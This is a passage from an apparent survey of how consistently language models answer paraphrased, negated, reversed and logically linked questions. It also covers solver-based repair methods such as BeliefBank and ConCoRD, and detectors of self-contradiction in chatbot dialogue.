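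They also trained BERT-base to answer more consistently. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the model gives candidate i under two patterns, the loss for that pair is

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

This is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard way to compare probability distributions. Suppose one pattern gives NBC a probability of 0.9 and ABC 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The loss is 0.54 with natural logarithms, although the model answers NBC both times. Like the symmetry loss for NLI, this loss does not favour the right answer.

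Elazar and colleagues combined this loss with ordinary word prediction on sentences stating the facts. They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%, and the share of facts the model got right on every pattern from 27.3% to 33.2%. Much of this improvement came from training on the sentences, which without the consistency loss raised consistency to 60.9% and the share of facts right on every pattern to 30.9%. The more consistent model was no better at answering paraphrased questions about a passage of text.

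### Other languages, larger models and retrieved text

*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022) extended ParaRel to 46 languages by machine translation. Native speakers reviewed samples in eleven of them and judged 16% of the patterns wrong. Correcting these made little difference to the scores. The multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R both averaged 43% consistency across the languages, well below mBERT's 53% in English.

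Japanese seemed to be an exception, with 52% consistency for mBERT, partly because the model kept repeating the same common wrong answer. When Fierro and Søgaard counted only pairs that were both consistent and correct, mBERT scored 10% in Japanese and 28% in English. Punctuation also mattered, as removing the final full stop raised consistency in Chinese from 46% to 51%.

Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency …*, tested whether larger models or access to documents would make answers more consistent. They removed facts with conflicting entries, such as a games console listed as made by both Sony and Nintendo. They compared BERT with LLaMA, a family of much larger models from Meta, and with Atlas, which retrieves 20 passages from Wikipedia before answering.

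| Model | Right on original pattern | Pairs that agree | Right on every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48% | 60% | 29% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 75% | 71% | 43% |
| Atlas-base, 330 million parameters | 80% | 74% | 42% |
| Atlas-large, 880 million parameters | 81% | 77% | 47% |

Larger models were more consistent, but retrieval improved consistency far more for a given number of parameters. Atlas-base was 74% consistent with its retrieved passages and 60% consistent without them. When Hagström and colleagues gave it the same relevant passages for every wording of a fact, consistency rose to 79%. Identical but irrelevant passages lowered it to 61% or less, so keeping the retrieved text the same isn't enough. Even the best model in the table got every pattern right for fewer than half of the facts.

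Some of the remaining inconsistency comes from ParaRel itself. The allowed birthplaces include both Glasgow and Scotland, so two compatible answers can count as a disagreement. Some patterns produce unidiomatic sentences, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and all the models were less consistent on awkward sentences. Other questions are too easy because the subject's name contains the answer, as when a model is asked who makes the Nokia N9.

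### How many errors come from wording

A model may fail a question because it cannot solve the problem or because the wording misleads it. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) estimated how much each cause contributes to errors. They collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems with two possible answers. In some of the problems, the model had to decide whether new information made a conclusion more or less likely.

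Their measure, P_C, is the probability that a model is either right on both of two paraphrases or wrong on both. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then

P_C = average of θ² + (1 − θ)².

Consider two models that are both 80% accurate. One gets every paraphrase right for 80% of the problems and every paraphrase wrong for the rest, so its P_C is 1, and wording makes no difference. The other gets 80% of the paraphrases right for each problem. Its P_C is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and all of its errors depend on wording. For a model with accuracy A, the share of the variation in correctness that comes from wording is

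(1 − P_C) / (2A(1 − A)).

On one of the four sets of problems, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model had an accuracy of 84.6% and a P_C of 90.1%, which gives a share of 38%. These figures also mean that when the model got a problem wrong, it had about a 32% chance of getting another paraphrase of it right. On another set, a model that only counted words and short phrases had a P_C of 100% but an accuracy of 52.4%, barely better than guessing.

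The paraphrases were looser than ParaRel's. For example, "The man saved 10% with a coupon" could replace "The man got a discount". Srikanth and colleagues checked that the answer to each problem stayed the same, but some of the effect may come from added details rather than the wording alone. On three of the four sets, RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones, so tests that rely on automatic paraphrasing may make models look more consistent than they are.

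Later work has applied similar measures to newer models. *RoParQ* (2025) takes the standard deviation of accuracy across paraphrases of each question, averages these deviations over the questions and reports the negative base-2 logarithm of that average. A score one point higher therefore means half the average variation.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, once in words close to the source and once in more natural language. In 104 comparisons, the distribution of scores did not differ significantly between the two wordings. The models may still have got different facts right each time, because opposite errors can produce equal scores, as BECEL's swapped sentence pairs illustrate. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on cases in which a model answers the original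 question correctly but fails on a paraphrase.

### Adding "not"

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, changed the meaning of the sentences instead of preserving it. They added "not" to LAMA's sentences and checked whether a model still filled the blank with the same word. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". It even gave "Plato" a higher probability in "Platonism is not named after ___" than in the same sentence without "not". (A stray word could mislead it too: after "Talk?", it completed "Birds can ___" with "talk".)

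Across eight groups of facts, BERT-large gave the same top answer to a sentence and its negation in 0.3% to 54.2% of cases. The lowest figure, for dates of birth, does not indicate success, because the answers to the negated sentences were often nonsense. The test only detects repetition, so a model can pass by giving any other word.

Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT had seen too few negated sentences in training. They trained a new BERT model on artificial statements such as "x is good" and "x is not bad", half of them negated. It learned about 90% of the statements it saw but correctly completed only about 20% of the unseen ones, even though these followed from the same patterns. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every unseen sentence correctly. BERT could therefore learn negation from labels, although it had not learned it from word prediction.

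Current models still often repeat an answer when the question is negated. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They considered only cases where the model answered the first question correctly, so repeating that answer to the second was certain to be wrong. The models repeated it in 37% to 71% of these cases, with 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. People rarely ask what is not the capital of a country, so such errors are probably less common in ordinary use.

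When the models did change their answer, they nearly always chose something of the right type, such as another city. They repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced the reason inside several open models, chiefly Google's Gemma 3 12B. The word "not" weakens the retrieval of "Madrid" and strengthens a favoured substitute, such as "Paris". This can fail to rule out the original answer if "Madrid" starts with too much support, or if the favoured substitute is itself the answer to avoid.

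They then trained Gemma to amplify its response to "not", with a larger correction where it had been more confident. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on questions of the kind used in training, and from 47% to 85% on five other question sets. Ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers raised the share equally well, but mostly by teaching the model a few stock replies. When the model's most common reply was the answer it had to avoid, fine-tuning reduced its success rate from 34% to 19%.

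### The reversal curse

A model can also recall a fact in one direction but not in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. They worded each fact in many ways but kept the name and description in the same order.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
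|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |

When the question was reversed to ask for the name, GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Models can easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so they can follow the logic but fail to apply it to facts they learned in training.

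A similar gap appeared with real facts. GPT-4 could name celebrities' parents 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the child in only 33% of those pairs, even with ten attempts at each. It named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son.

A model that fails the reversed question does not necessarily contradict itself. If it replies that it does not know who Pfeiffer's son is, that reply does not conflict with its earlier answer. Even a different name might be correct, because a parent can have several children. The reversal curse is evidence of incomplete recall, and only some of the failures are self-contradictions.

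Models such as GPT-3 learn to predict later words from earlier ones, which would explain why order matters. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with controlled experiments. The models had learned that one relation was the inverse of another, and training on both orders made them about equally accurate in each direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues had already improved reverse recall in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by training models on text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

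These remedies may not give the model a single fact that it can use in either direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports signs that models trained this way store the two directions as separate entries. This fits an earlier finding by Berglund and colleagues that training GPT-3 on some facts in both orders did not help it reverse the others.

The gap is smaller in the recent models that Calderon and colleagues tested. They asked in both directions about facts that a model could reproduce when given the original Wikipedia context. Without writing out any reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. Reasoning reduced the gap from nine percentage points to two. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the thirteen models, so the models could recognise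 answers that they failed to produce. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 33%, partly because Calderon and colleagues removed questions with more than one right answer.

### Do tests of knowledge agree with each other?

Calderon and colleagues say that a model knows a fact only if it usually answers correctly under both wordings and in both directions. Other researchers try to tell from a single question whether a model knows the answer. They may look at the probability of its answer, ask how confident it is, or add "none of the above" to the options and see whether the model chooses it. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, tested whether six such methods give stable results.

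The researchers added typos or spaces to multiple-choice questions, or shuffled the options, none of which should affect what a model knows. With the "none of the above" method, shuffling didn't change whether Mistral 7B was classified as knowing the answer for 93% of the questions. But this method rarely classifies an answer as unknown to a model. It did so for about 9% of the questions in at least one version, and for only about 2% in both.

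Different methods also disagreed about the same model. For Mistral 7B, the "none of the above" and stated-confidence methods gave the same verdict on 54% of the questions in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but on only 7% of those in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Zhao and colleagues found that the usual procedure for choosing a confidence cut-off sometimes picked extreme values, so that a method accepted or rejected nearly everything. Replacing those values with 0.5 made the stated-confidence method's verdicts on HellaSwag considerably more stable. Testing larger models did not reliably help. The "none of the above" method was most stable on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and less stable on one with 70 billion.

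## Checking answers against rules that link facts

A model can answer every paraphrase of a question the same way and still contradict itself across different questions, as Macaw did about the sparrow's feet. To find these contradictions, testers need rules for how the answer to one question limits the answer to another.

### Questions that follow from an answer

Some rules come from the question itself. If a rose's colour is red, the answer to "Is the rose red?" must be yes. Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, wrote a program that generates such follow-up questions for two existing tests, VQA (questions about photographs) and SQuAD (questions about paragraphs of text). If the answer to "What room is this?" is "bathroom", the program can generate "Is this a bathroom?", "Is there a bathroom in the picture?" and "Is this a kitchen?" For SQuAD, it uses the answer to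 form a new question about the same fact. If the answer to "When did Zhenjin die?" is "1285", the new question is "Who died in 1285?"

To check that each original question and answer implied the answer to its follow-up, Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowdworkers the original pair without the photograph. The workers answered 99% of the follow-ups, and 97% of those answers were correct. They answered only 13% of other questions about the same photographs.

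The consistency score is the share of follow-up questions that a model answers correctly after answering the original question correctly, so it doesn't measure whether a model's wrong answers are consistent with each other. The seven models tested averaged between 71% and 75%. The three VQA models were worst at ruling out alternative answers, scoring 42% to 50%, no better than chance. One model counted one bird in a photograph, then answered that there were two birds and that there were none. That model had a component built for counting, but after counting correctly it rejected the next higher number only 22% of the time. Numbers appeared in 12.3% of VQA's answers but only 0.3% of its questions, so the models had little practice at reading numbers in questions.

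Adding follow-ups to the training data raised the VQA models' consistency on new machine-generated follow-ups from 72–75% to 94–95%. Their consistency on follow-ups written by crowdworkers rose by only three to six percentage points, because the models had mostly learned the question patterns of the program that generated the follow-ups.

Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, also extended the training data, using symmetry and transitivity. Here symmetry means that reversing a comparison reverses the answer. If Time Inc. owns *Golf Magazine* but not a second magazine, the second is the answer to "Which one is not owned by Time Inc?" For transitivity, they combined questions about causes. If a tsunami makes wood moister, and moister wood weathers more, then a tsunami leads to more weathering.

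They trained RoBERTa with and without the extra examples. On comparison questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires reading several paragraphs, the share of cases that broke a rule fell from 65.2% to 6.3%, and the accuracy score rose from 75.5 to 78.0. The original training data contained no reversed pairs, and RoBERTa trained only on that data often gave the same answer to a question and its opposite. The improvement was smaller on WIQA, a test of cause and effect, where violations fell from 12.0% to 6.0%. Extra examples made by swapping in synonyms left WIQA violations at 12.3%, so the logical content of the new examples mattered, not just their number. Adding a consistency loss like the one used for NLI helped a little on WIQA but slightly increased violations on HotpotQA.

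### BeliefBank

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) corrects the model's answers afterwards without changing the model, whereas both previous methods train it. The system stores each answer as a "belief", with a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight between 0 and 1 taken from the model's confidence. Constraints also have weights. The system looks for the set of labels that minimises the total weight of the answers it changes and the constraints it leaves broken.

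Suppose a model answers that a swallow is a bird (weight 0.9) and that a swallow is a fish (weight 0.6), and the rule that nothing is both has weight 1.0. Each answer can be labelled true or false, so there are four possible sets of labels.

| A swallow is a bird | A swallow is a fish | What is overruled | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | The rule | 1.0 |
| True | False | The "fish" answer | 0.6 |
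| False | True | The "bird" answer | 0.9 |
| False | False | Both answers | 1.5 |

The second set has the lowest total penalty, so the system changes the "fish" answer to false. If the rule had a weight of only 0.5, leaving the contradiction in place would have the lowest penalty. Twenty answers can be labelled true or false in more than a million ways, so Kassner and colleagues used a weighted MaxSAT solver, a program designed to find the set of labels with the lowest penalty without listing every set.

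The 2,612 constraints came mainly from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Of these, 1,836 are implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". The other 776 express 388 mutually exclusive pairs, with one rule in each direction. Kassner and colleagues also added weaker reverse rules, for example that anything with a tail is a dog, a cat or another tailed thing on a list. Without these, the solver could satisfy every rule by labelling everything false.

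A second mechanism, called feedback, adds the model's earlier answers to the prompt. Macaw wrongly answered that a swallow has gills, but it answered correctly when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. The system adds three stored beliefs about the same animal or plant to each new question, either choosing them at random or using the constraints to find those most likely to clash with a wrong answer.

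Kassner and colleagues tested Macaw on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, in ten batches. Because most of the statements are false, they measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of "true" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of true statements labelled "true"):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Consistency is one minus the conditional violation rate. The table gives percentages after the last batch.

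| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With random reminders | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| With relevant reminders | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With relevant reminders and the solver | 86.6 | 97.0 |

Macaw's recall was about 98% but its precision only about 54%, because it answered "yes" far too often, even when asked whether a poodle is a bathroom. Rules that make two categories mutually exclusive are well suited to correcting this kind of error. For example, Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have contradicted other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

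Random reminders raised F1 by more than eight points without making the answers any more consistent. Kassner and colleagues speculated that a reminder may draw attention to a useful fact or settle an ambiguity. For example, "a swallow has wings" makes it clear that the question is about the bird. The reminders also worked better when they included answers the system had already improved. When they asked every question again with reminders drawn from Macaw's original answers to all the other questions, F1 reached only 74.5%.

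### Rules from an NLI model

BeliefBank works only where someone has supplied the rules. Mitchell and colleagues' ConCoRD replaces those rules with the predictions of an NLI model. The question-answering model proposes one or more answers to each question, with probabilities. A second model rewrites these as statements, which the NLI model compares. A MaxSAT solver then chooses the best combination of answers.

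In the paper's example, a model's top answer is "Tbilisi" for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. To illustrate the calculation with invented probabilities, suppose the model gives "Tbilisi" 0.9 for Georgia, and "Tbilisi" 0.6 and "Kabul" 0.4 for Afghanistan. Each answer contributes its odds, p/(1 − p), which are 9, 1.5 and 0.67. If the NLI model is 90% confident that the two "Tbilisi" statements contradict each other, choosing both multiplies the score by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

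- Tbilisi for both: 9 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.35
- Tbilisi for Georgia, Kabul for Afghanistan: 9 × 0.67 = 6

The second combination scores best, so ConCoRD changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul. Two settings, tuned on separate data, control how much weight the NLI model's predictions get relative to the original answers and how confident the model must be before ConCoRD uses a prediction.

Mitchell and colleagues tested two sizes of Macaw on BeliefBank's facts. They also ran ConCoRD with the handwritten rules in place of the NLI model.

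| Model | F1: alone, handwritten rules, NLI model | Consistency: alone, handwritten rules, NLI model |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | 83.1, 86.2, 91.4 | 83.5, 93.4, 92.0 |
| Macaw-3B | 85.5, 90.5, 93.1 | 87.1, 93.6, 94.7 |

The NLI model improved F1 more than the handwritten rules did, perhaps because ConCoRD could discard doubtful relations. These scores cannot be compared with those in the BeliefBank paper, because Mitchell and colleagues counted 12,636 facts and 4,060 constraints and Macaw-Large started from a much higher F1.

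ConCoRD also introduced errors. For Macaw-3B, it corrected 723 answers but made 277 correct ones wrong, so about 28% of these changes were harmful. The share was 29% in two other experiments, one with questions about images and one with questions from Google searches. Sometimes the second model garbled the statement, so the NLI model had nothing useful to compare. In other cases, a confident wrong answer overturned a correct one. No NLI model was best on every task, and Mitchell and colleagues could not tell in advance which would suit a new task.

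Combining the rules can also cause a true statement to be rejected. If the statement entails twenty others and the model gets a few of those wrong, rejecting it can be the way to remove the conflicts with the smallest penalty. Mitchell and colleagues therefore gave extra credit when a statement and its consequence were both accepted, which raised F1 for Macaw-3B from 88.6 to 93.1.

### When the solver agrees on a falsehood

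Most everyday rules have exceptions, so they can mislead a solver. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. It had also answered that rats have tails and catch mice, and BeliefBank's weak reverse rules counted each of these as a sign of being a cat. Together, the weak rules outweighed a strong rule to the contrary, and the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat". Ten rules weighted 0.11 each outweigh one weighted 1.0, even if all ten are poor evidence.

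A solver can also produce wrong answers when every rule is true. Swapping the weights of the two answers about the swallow makes "a swallow is a fish" part of the solution with the lowest penalty, which is still 0.6. Reminders can spread errors in a similar way. A reminder of an earlier wrong answer, that a poodle is not a mammal, changed Macaw's answer to whether a poodle is a dog from yes to no.

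BeliefBank shows that answers can be consistent without being accurate. After the first batch, a tenth of the questions, the solver had made the answers 98.2% consistent, but F1 was only 72.3%, three points above Macaw alone. By the last batch, F1 had risen to 85.8% and consistency had fallen to 96.0%. The solver probably made better choices later because it had more answers about each animal or plant to compare.

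Even the later F1 scores need some caution, because Kassner and colleagues labelled only some of the facts by hand and derived the other labels from the implications and exclusions. They call the resulting labels "silver" because the rules have exceptions. Where a rule fails, the answer key can contain the same error as the solver's output, so a wrong answer is scored as correct. Part of the gain in F1 may therefore come from closer agreement with the rules rather than from more accurate answers.

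Outside information helps with this problem. In a brief trial, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs, an average of six, after the first batch. This raised final F1 and consistency by two points each, beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), describes later methods that build on these ideas. Maieutic Prompting has a model explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false, then uses a solver to find the answer that best fits the explanations. LoCo-LMs trains the model to follow the rules. Cheng and colleagues point out that most methods address one kind of rule, and that making a model more consistent with one kind need not make it more consistent with the others. A full check of transitivity also takes a lot of computation, because it involves testing statements three at a time. For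 100 statements, that is about a million ordered combinations.

### Rules applied to probabilities

In 2026, Richardson and colleagues tested five kinds of rule side by side with a benchmark called ProbCT. They used the probability that a pretrained model gives a particular next word, such as "dog" or "mammal" after "A golden retriever is a". They did not ask models to state probabilities, as tests of whether forecasts obey the laws of probability do. They also did not repair any answers.

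A next-word probability differs from the probability that a statement is true, because many words can sensibly follow the same opening and their probabilities must share a total of 1. Richardson and colleagues therefore multiply each word's odds by an estimate of the number of plausible continuations. If there are about 50, a word with a probability of 0.02 gets odds of about 1, which is a score of about 0.5.

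They then treat the scores as the probabilities of independent true-or-false events and calculate how likely the rule is to hold. For "if p, then q", this is

1 − p(1 − q).

A case counts as consistent if the model scores above the chance level, which is 0.75 for this rule. The table shows the percentage of consistent cases for the smallest and largest model tested in each family. Model sizes are in parameters (M for million, B for billion).

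| Rule | Gemma 3: 270M, 12B | Llama 3: 1B, 8B | Qwen3: 0.6B, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 81.0, 40.4 | 52.7, 35.2 | 76.4, 56.4 |
| Implication (a dog is a mammal) | 79.7, 45.2 | 68.7, 50.0 | 82.8, 64.1 |
| Negation | 18.5, 19.2 | 23.1, 22.7 | 17.2, 20.9 |
| Exclusive categories (mammal or reptile) | 48.7, 54.7 | 64.0, 60.0 | 58.2, 65.9 |
| Exclusive places (France or Germany) | 18.5, 23.8 | 31.5, 16.1 | 9.1, 12.6 |

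The last three rules require exactly one of two continuations to hold. A model beats chance on them only if one score is above 0.5 and the other is below. On negation, this happened in about a fifth of cases. In the rest, the model rated the same word as likely both with and without "not", or as unlikely both times. A model can also pass these rules with a false answer, for example if it rates "reptile" as likely and "mammal" as unlikely for a golden retriever.

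The larger models score lower on implication because they favour different words from the smaller models. The smallest Gemma model gave the specific word (p) an average score of 0.53 and the broader word (q) 0.70. For the largest, the averages were 0.70 and 0.45. With these averages, the formula gives 0.84 for the smallest model, above the chance level of 0.75, and 0.62 for the largest, below it.

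Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. People usually call a golden retriever a dog, and a model that predicts text well should reflect that, so it could give "mammal" a low score and still classify a golden retriever as a mammal when asked. The adjustment for the number of plausible words is meant to separate whether an answer is true from how often people use it, but it may not do so completely.

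The scores also depend on the choice of adjustment. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's score for exclusive places rose from 23.8% to 44.4% under one alternative and 59.4% under another. Negation scores stayed low under all three adjustments, and larger models still did worse on implication and transitivity, so those findings are more reliable.

### Several questions about one case

A tester can avoid exceptions to rules by stating the rules as part of the problem. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) wrote 390 short case files on matters such as scheduling and access to buildings or data. Each case file has about five related questions. For each question, the model must decide whether the case file entails a statement, contradicts it or leaves it unknown.

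The system translates each answer into logic. "Entailed" commits the model to the statement, "contradicted" commits it to the opposite, and "unknown" commits it to nothing. A solver then checks whether all the commitments and the case file can be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies a group of answers that conflict, and the model gets up to two attempts to revise them. In one example, a model answered that two meetings could overlap and that no overlap would exceed the room's capacity. The case file implied that an overlap between these two meetings would exceed it, so the system withdrew the first answer.

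Salla and colleagues compared this method with three others on five open models released in 2024 and 2025. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Correct answers | Consistent sets | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Written reasoning before the answer | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 attempts | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
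| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

The share of consistent sets rose from 46–55% to 88–92% for the other four models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B). The exact size of the gain is uncertain because DeepSeek-R1 starts at 62% consistent sets and 68% correct answers in a second comparison in the same paper.

The large rise in consistency is also less impressive than it looks, because the solver enforces the same condition that the score measures. Accuracy is a more independent test. The full method was about as accurate as written reasoning and slightly less accurate than majority voting, though it took much less time than voting. The translation into logic can also fail, and a manual check found that about 93% of translations were correct.

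A set fails if two answers conflict with each other or if a single answer conflicts with the case file. The 44% of sets that DeepSeek-R1 failed when answering directly are therefore not all self-contradictions.

The check misses some errors. After repair, 15% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were still wrong, but only 6% of its sets were inconsistent. If the sets are of equal size, at least 15% of them must contain a wrong answer, so at least 9% were consistent but contained a wrong answer. If the errors were spread at random over sets of five, about half of the sets would be consistent but contain a wrong answer. When the translation is correct, the remaining errors all involve the label "unknown". Either the model answered "unknown" although the case file settles the question, or it gave a definite answer that the case file neither supports nor rules out.

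## Detecting contradictions in dialogue

A chatbot can contradict itself in conversation, for example by calling itself a lawyer and later a doctor, even if no one has prepared a pair of related questions. To find such cases, researchers use a detector, a model or procedure that decides whether two texts contradict each other. Most early detectors were NLI models trained on conversation.

### Dialogue NLI

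*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) took its sentences from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which each speaker plays a character described in a few sentences. Crowdworkers reduced each of these 10,832 persona sentences to a triple, such as (I, have pet, dog) for "I have a pet dog". A program then attached the triples to matching lines of dialogue.

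The labels follow from the triples. Two sentences with the same triple entail each other. Two sentences contradict each other if their triples differ as "like" and "dislike" do, or "short" and "tall", or three sisters and four. A pair is neutral if one sentence is about a car and the other about a pet.

This method produced 310,110 training pairs without anyone writing a contradiction, but its rules are crude. For example, two different professions always count as a contradiction, although one person can have both. Welleck and colleagues accept this because they define contradiction more broadly than SNLI does: two lines contradict each other if the same character is unlikely to say both. Three annotators checked each of the 16,500 test pairs, and at least two agreed with the automatic label for 75% of them.

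On those 75%, the best detector was 92.5% accurate. A weaker network scored 90.0% when trained on the dialogue pairs but only 47.0% when trained on SNLI, so training on SNLI's photo captions transferred poorly to dialogue.

Welleck and colleagues then used the detector to rerank a chatbot's candidate replies. If sᵢ is the chatbot's score for a reply and cᵢ is the detector's highest confidence that the reply contradicts a persona sentence (0 if it finds no contradiction), the new score is

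sᵢ − (s₁ − s₁₀) cᵢ,

where s₁ and s₁₀ are the best and tenth-best original scores. If the detector is certain that the top reply contradicts the persona, that reply drops to the score of the tenth.

The share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the persona fell from 32.5% to 9.0% on test cases about possessions, from 17.6% to 4.1% on those about likes, and from 8.0% to 5.7% on those about personal attributes. These tests favour the detector, because the same triple rules produced both the contradictory replies and the detector's training labels. When people chatted with both versions of the chatbot, the share of lines they marked as contradictory fell only from 23% to 19%, or from 25% to 16% after adjusting for how strict each person was.

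The reranker compared replies only with the persona, which is a supplied text, and not with the chatbot's own earlier lines. The chatbot could therefore still contradict anything it had made up during the conversation.

### DECODE

*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECODE, a dataset for detecting whether a speaker's last line contradicts the conversation so far. Crowdworkers took parts of existing conversations between people and added one or two lines, so that the last one contradicted something the same speaker had said. They also marked the lines it contradicted. They wrote 17,713 such dialogues, covering general topics as well as personal facts.

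Three other people checked some of the dialogues, and all three agreed on 65% of them. These 4,121 dialogues became the validation and test data, so the contradictions in the test are all clear. Nie and colleagues added an equal number of unaltered conversations as examples without a contradiction.

They also collected 764 dialogues between people and chatbots, half of which end with the bot contradicting itself. One bot said it was a stay-at-home mom and then, when asked how many children it had, said it had none yet. Some of the people were told to goad the bots into contradicting themselves.

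Nie and colleagues compared two ways of using a detector. The first gives it the whole history at once, with markers showing who is speaking. The second pairs the last line with each earlier line by the same speaker and keeps the highest score:

score = max f(uᵢ, uₙ),

where uₙ is the last line, uᵢ is an earlier one, and f is the detector's probability of a contradiction. The second method also shows which earlier line caused the alarm.

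They also tested both methods on two altered versions of the test dialogues. In one, they inserted two random lines between the contradictory statements, which left the correct answer as "contradiction". In the other, they removed the lines that the last line contradicted, so the correct answer became "no contradiction". The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa detectors trained on DECODE.

| Test | Whole history | Line by line |
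|---|---|---|
| Human-written dialogues | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Human-bot dialogues | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Contradicted lines removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The whole-history detector still reported a contradiction in about two-thirds of the dialogues that no longer contained one. It had probably learned to recognise the kind of line people write when asked to contradict themselves. This shortcut works on the ordinary test and on the dialogues with extra lines, where the detector did not have this problem. It works less well on real bots, which do not write like crowdworkers.

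Even the line-by-line detector raised many false alarms on complete conversations, where contradictions are rare. The 764 human-bot conversations contain 8,933 lines, of which 381 are contradictory. The detector found 74% of the contradictions, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. That amounts to about 1,180 alarms, about 900 of them false.

Taking the highest score may add to the problem, because each earlier line is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of pairs and its errors were independent, it would flag 18% of lines that contradict nothing in the 20 lines before them.

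Across bots, the detector's average score correlated at 0.81 with the rate at which people found contradictions, so the average could help rank bots even though most of the detector's individual alarms were wrong.

Nie and colleagues also used the detector to choose among candidate replies from BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. They picked half of the test cases from points where BlenderBot had contradicted itself, so the rates below are unusually high.

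| How BlenderBot generated candidates | Flagged by the detector, before and after reranking | Judged contradictory by people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (the likeliest replies) | 38.1%, 22.7% | 38.3%, 32.0% |
| Random sampling | 29.0%, 1.1% | 31.8%, 25.6% |

With random sampling, the detector could nearly always find a reply that it did not flag, yet people still found contradictions in a quarter of the chosen replies. Beam search gave the detector less choice, as many candidates were rewordings of one another. Once a detector has selected the replies, its score is a poor measure of their consistency, because the remaining contradictions are mostly ones it cannot detect.

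Comparing only one speaker's lines also misses contradictions that depend on what the other speaker said. Suppose a user asks "Do you have any pets?" and the bot answers "Yes, two", then later says "I've never owned an animal". The detector compares the later sentence with "Yes, two", whose meaning is unclear without the question. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, giving the example of a pronoun that refers to something the other speaker mentioned.

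### Contradictions written by models

*A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2024) presents 10,503 contradictory replies from eight models, including several versions of BlenderBot, Meta's OPT-66B and ChatGPT. The researchers looked for conversations that end with a follow-up question, because models often contradict their earlier statements when they have to refer back to them. In one conversation, a speaker mentions hurting a toe doing ballet, and the other asks how often they practise. One model, continuing as the first speaker, generated a reply saying the speaker did not do ballet and had only been watching a performance.

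Three people judged each reply. A reply counted as contradictory if at least two of them judged it contradictory, and as consistent only if all three judged it consistent. On average, about 30% of the replies to a question were contradictory, but Sato and colleagues chose questions likely to cause contradictions, so this is not the rate in ordinary conversation.

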